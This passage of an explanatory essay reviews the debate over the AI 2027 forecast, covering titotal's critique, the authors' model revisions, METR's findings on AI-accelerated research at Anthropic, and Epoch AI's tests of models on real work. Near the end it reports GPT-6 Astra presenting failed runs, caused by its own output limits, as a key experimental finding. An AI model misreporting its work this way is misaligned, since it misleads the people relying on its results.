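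titotal also found that the code for the second method never uses the curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. For the date when AIs match the best humans on them, it uses the forecasters' own estimates, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. At first titotal called this a falsehood and said that the write-up had left the dates out. They were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal corrected the post and apologised, but still thought that readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the result.

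The most embarrassing discovery was that the forecasting model hadn't produced a graph shown in AI 2027, in which a smooth curve ran through METR's data to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the graph, sometimes with new AI models added to show that they were on trend. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%, so that it would reach the milestone at about the right time. The original graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Lifland compared the curve with actual simulations that reach the milestone in March 2027, it lay at the edge of their range.

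One commenter called the graph deceptive. Lifland apologised and said he had meant to replace it with a real simulation before the launch but ran out of time. He added that the correct graph would have shown the newest models slightly above the predicted trend, so the mistake hadn't made the forecast look better on that point. Still, people had been comparing new data with a curve that didn't represent the actual forecast.

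### Six futures from eleven data points

METR's trend then had only eleven data points, and titotal showed how little they constrain forecasts by comparing two curves fitted to them. The first was superexponential, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes and each doubling taking about 8% less time than the last. The second accelerated more gently. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

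titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a story to justify it, and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's horizon | Reaches Lifland's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings shrink by 20% | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
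| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The range is a good reason not to trust any one row. It gives little support to the view that superhuman coders are decades away, since five of the six curves reach both horizons by 2035. titotal attributed this to assumptions the curves share, including that METR's tasks are a good measure of progress towards a superhuman coder, and didn't accept all of those assumptions.

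### Lifland's reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted the errors about the graph and the release dates, promised to clarify the write-up, and awarded titotal $500 under their bounty programme. They also agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the second method. But they did not think the critique overturned the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for its two methods, but gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but ruled out built-in acceleration would still get more than 10%. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then edited the reply to say that it might.

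Lifland defended personal judgement as a legitimate input because some important factors have no good data, and leaving them out is also a choice. On RE-Bench, for example, when titotal let a program fit the curve freely, it put the ceiling close to the best score so far, as if AIs had almost stopped improving. Lifland pointed out that this ceiling was about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right to overrule the fit, but forecasters who rely on judgement should say so where readers will see it. Lifland conceded that the appendix didn't state this prominently, but he hesitated to add a disclaimer because he thought it might lead non-specialists to dismiss the forecast entirely.

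Lifland defended the model more broadly as the "least bad" one available. He said publishing it showed people where the team's estimates came from and gave critics something to improve on. A commenter objected that being the best available doesn't make a forecast good, and that the technical details looked like free parameters adjusted to fit the team's intuitions. Lifland agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. He said he had tried not to tune them to his existing beliefs, though he probably had to some extent, and that the modelling had also changed those beliefs. The modelling was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028.

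titotal objected most to people making life decisions on the basis of "shoddy toy models", and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. A writer who works on AI governance praised the technical critique but disputed this advice. Such plans may not exist in policy, where the best preparation for AGI in three years differs from the best preparation for AGI in thirty. Carrying on as normal is also a bet on a forecast, usually one that nobody has written down. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it would apply equally to a model with a median of 2032. It doesn't make the extra precision of AI 2027's model worth anything.

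### How the authors changed their method

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, replaced both methods with a single model. It still extended METR's trend, but to a slightly weaker milestone called the automated coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It measured progress against effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, instead of against the calendar.

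With Lifland's central settings, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from changes to how the model handled research speed-ups. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement tends to need more research than the last. It had also overestimated how much AIs would help before they could code by themselves, partly because of a bug. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. The team said that these improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. This supports titotal's general complaint that the old model's structure was shaky, although titotal hadn't found most of these faults.

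The rebuilt model kept the disputed curve. Replacing it with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. He wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend. He didn't know how to extend it or what horizon would be enough, and he had noticed that a model could get better at some tasks but receive a lower score because of how METR fits its curve. In February 2026, METR published a simpler model by its researcher Thomas Kwa, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

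That spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, largely because new models had kept up the faster trend. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data can justify the first change, but the second was a judgement about the required horizon, which measuring the trend can't settle.

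In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepted this criticism, saying that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Fourteen months earlier, titotal had criticized the same curve. The update kept time horizons as one of three methods and gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

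The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The choice of threshold matters much less here than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months.

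The difficulty now is choosing a starting value for coding uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the simple forecast to May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Coding uplift is closer than time horizon to what the authors want to predict, but it is much harder to measure.

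The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. It relates revenue to a general index of AI ability, and then requires a guess about how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but they acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his. After adjusting for factors outside the model, their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

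## Has the unreliability of AI delayed the timetable, as critics expected?

Marcus also objects to AI 2027 because he thinks AI makes too many mistakes to take over research, and his May 2025 essay contains several predictions that anyone can now check. He expected agents to keep hallucinating and making "boneheaded errors", since companies build them on the same language models that have always done so. He expected systems like Agent-1 to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years, and saw only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. His evidence was mostly historical. For example, in 2012 people were promising driverless cars for everyone by 2017, but by May 2025 the cars ran in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities.

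Small error rates matter because long tasks have many steps. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can detect its mistakes. An agent that writes software can check its work by running the program, but one that writes a research plan has no such test.

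Marcus makes a similar distinction about training. In AI 2027, Agent-2 improves every day by learning from synthetic data, which is training material that AI produces. Marcus accepts that this method has brought considerable gains in mathematics and programming, where companies can generate endless problems and verify the answers. But nobody can verify synthetic data about a drone war between India and Pakistan, or about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy, so he expected progress to be lopsided. In a footnote, he quotes his co-author Ernest Davis, who objected to the scenario's claim that AI would have "PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. Davis suspected that people who make such predictions don't know what expertise involves in any field except, possibly, computer science.

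Other sceptics had similar doubts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents still lacked basic cognitive abilities and would take about a decade to get right. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that people, including doctors, were already adopting chatbots quickly. In a joint statement in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI might keep failing at mundane tasks even after beating most existing benchmarks, and that "strong AGI" might not arrive this decade but would not be a normal technology if it did. Slow adoption is a weaker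 objection to AI 2027 than unreliability, since the scenario needs only one company to use AI for its own research.

### The authors grade their own predictions

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its account of 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives measurable predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

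Overall, the authors put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure depends on how they combined the results. The 15 predictions have a plain average of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. The authors averaged by category instead to keep computing power from dominating, even though this made their scenario look worse.

Some of AI 2027's predictions missed by a wide margin. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. AI also helped research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters now thought they had overestimated its help at the start. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached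 about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The descriptive predictions did better, but they are easier to grade generously. The scenario's unreliable agents of mid-2025 were much like the real ones, and the AI Futures Project thought real coding agents might have been slightly more reliable. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, but the authors thought the real lead was at most two months. A reader asked in the comments how they could grade this when they hadn't named the leading company. The authors wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count and graded them, so the individual results are worth checking as well as the total.

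Marcus's prediction about research agents held up well. AI 2027's authors conceded that by the end of 2025 AIs helped a lot with coding, "but not as much with other parts of AI research". His prediction that agents would remain demos for years was wrong, at least for coding. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. Revenue doesn't measure reliability, but that much of it suggests that customers were using the agent for real work.

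Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would delay the timetable but not invalidate it. The 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 would become about 32, so the takeoff, which the scenario places throughout 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's writers moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which graded the scenario again in August 2026, put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

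### The forecasts move later, then earlier

The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025, which set off the dispute over the scenario's title. The timelines shortened again in 2026. The table shows median dates for the automated coder, the coding milestone in their newer model.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
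| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project explained that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. The August medians are highly uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. These forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

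On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made a much bigger change to their forecasts. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

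### What METR found inside Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on models (including unreleased ones), computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

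The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Outsiders also can't check much of the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations. The public part rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards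 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

METR does have some independence from AI companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from these companies, although they give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to make its AI development look fast, but it was also publicly calling for the industry to slow down.

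Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By their reckoning, this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. By this measure, their latest model greatly underestimated the speed-up, although critics had argued for 18 months that the group's models predicted progress that was too fast.

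### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, calculates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by far more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this factor. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so between four and nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff were informally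 reporting a speed-up of about twelve.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he mainly disputes the numbers from Anthropic's staff. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models, and he doubts the staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, enough to speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

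This comparison probably understates the effect, because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and OpenAI may have been getting less out of its models than Anthropic was from its own. But self-reports have a poor record too. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that an earlier reported fourfold speed-up was really about 1.55 times.

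Tadepalli's other explanation is computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. A company has good reason to give researchers more computing power when they become more productive. Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt in which doubling the usual computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in AI assistance. If that effect simply multiplies with the 10 to 12% speedup from AI, progress is nearly 1.4 times as fast. This is within METR's range but well short of its central estimate. Tadepalli thinks AI contributed somewhat more than 10 to 12%, and that experiments mattered about as much as AI did.

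He also points to Google DeepMind, which had seemed to be falling behind but released competitive models again in autumn 2026. If AI assistance now determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. DeepMind's recovery therefore suggests that it doesn't, though the company may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

Even if these objections are right, the acceleration may be real, though its cause is less certain. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thought the METR report was strong evidence that AI would automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any large speed-up, but the shortage could still start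 to matter later.

### Checkable work and open-ended work

Marcus's argument about synthetic data has held up better than his timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, and companies had deliberately trained for them. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration. WeirdML had only about a year of early data, so a change would have been hard to detect, but the pattern fits Marcus's prediction of uneven gains.

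In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested models on the organisation's own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at those that called for judgement.

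One failure illustrates the errors Marcus had in mind. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code had worked, and no automatic check would have caught the mistake. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the AI's work on every task in the test if a person had submitted it. However, they had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

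In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in long tasks, because an AI that can't recognise better work is unlikely to notice when its own has gone wrong.

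Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, and people can still choose the questions and catch the errors. So unreliable AI can still speed up research a great deal, which Marcus didn't allow for in his argument. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do both itself. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate when that might happen by extrapolating "research taste", their term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and got dates between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028.

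Even then, other fields might take longer. Tadepalli argues that an AI could surpass everyone at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master work where success is harder to measure. METR studied only progress at Anthropic, so its report can't show whether AI would go on to master other fields quickly.

Marcus has not changed his view. At the end of August 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, offered to bet him a million dollars and pointed out that machines still make things up. In December he told a technology conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. His prediction is compatible with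 the AI 2027 authors' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because AGI is a broader milestone. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65%, so even the most confident of them gave Marcus about a one-in-three chance of being right.
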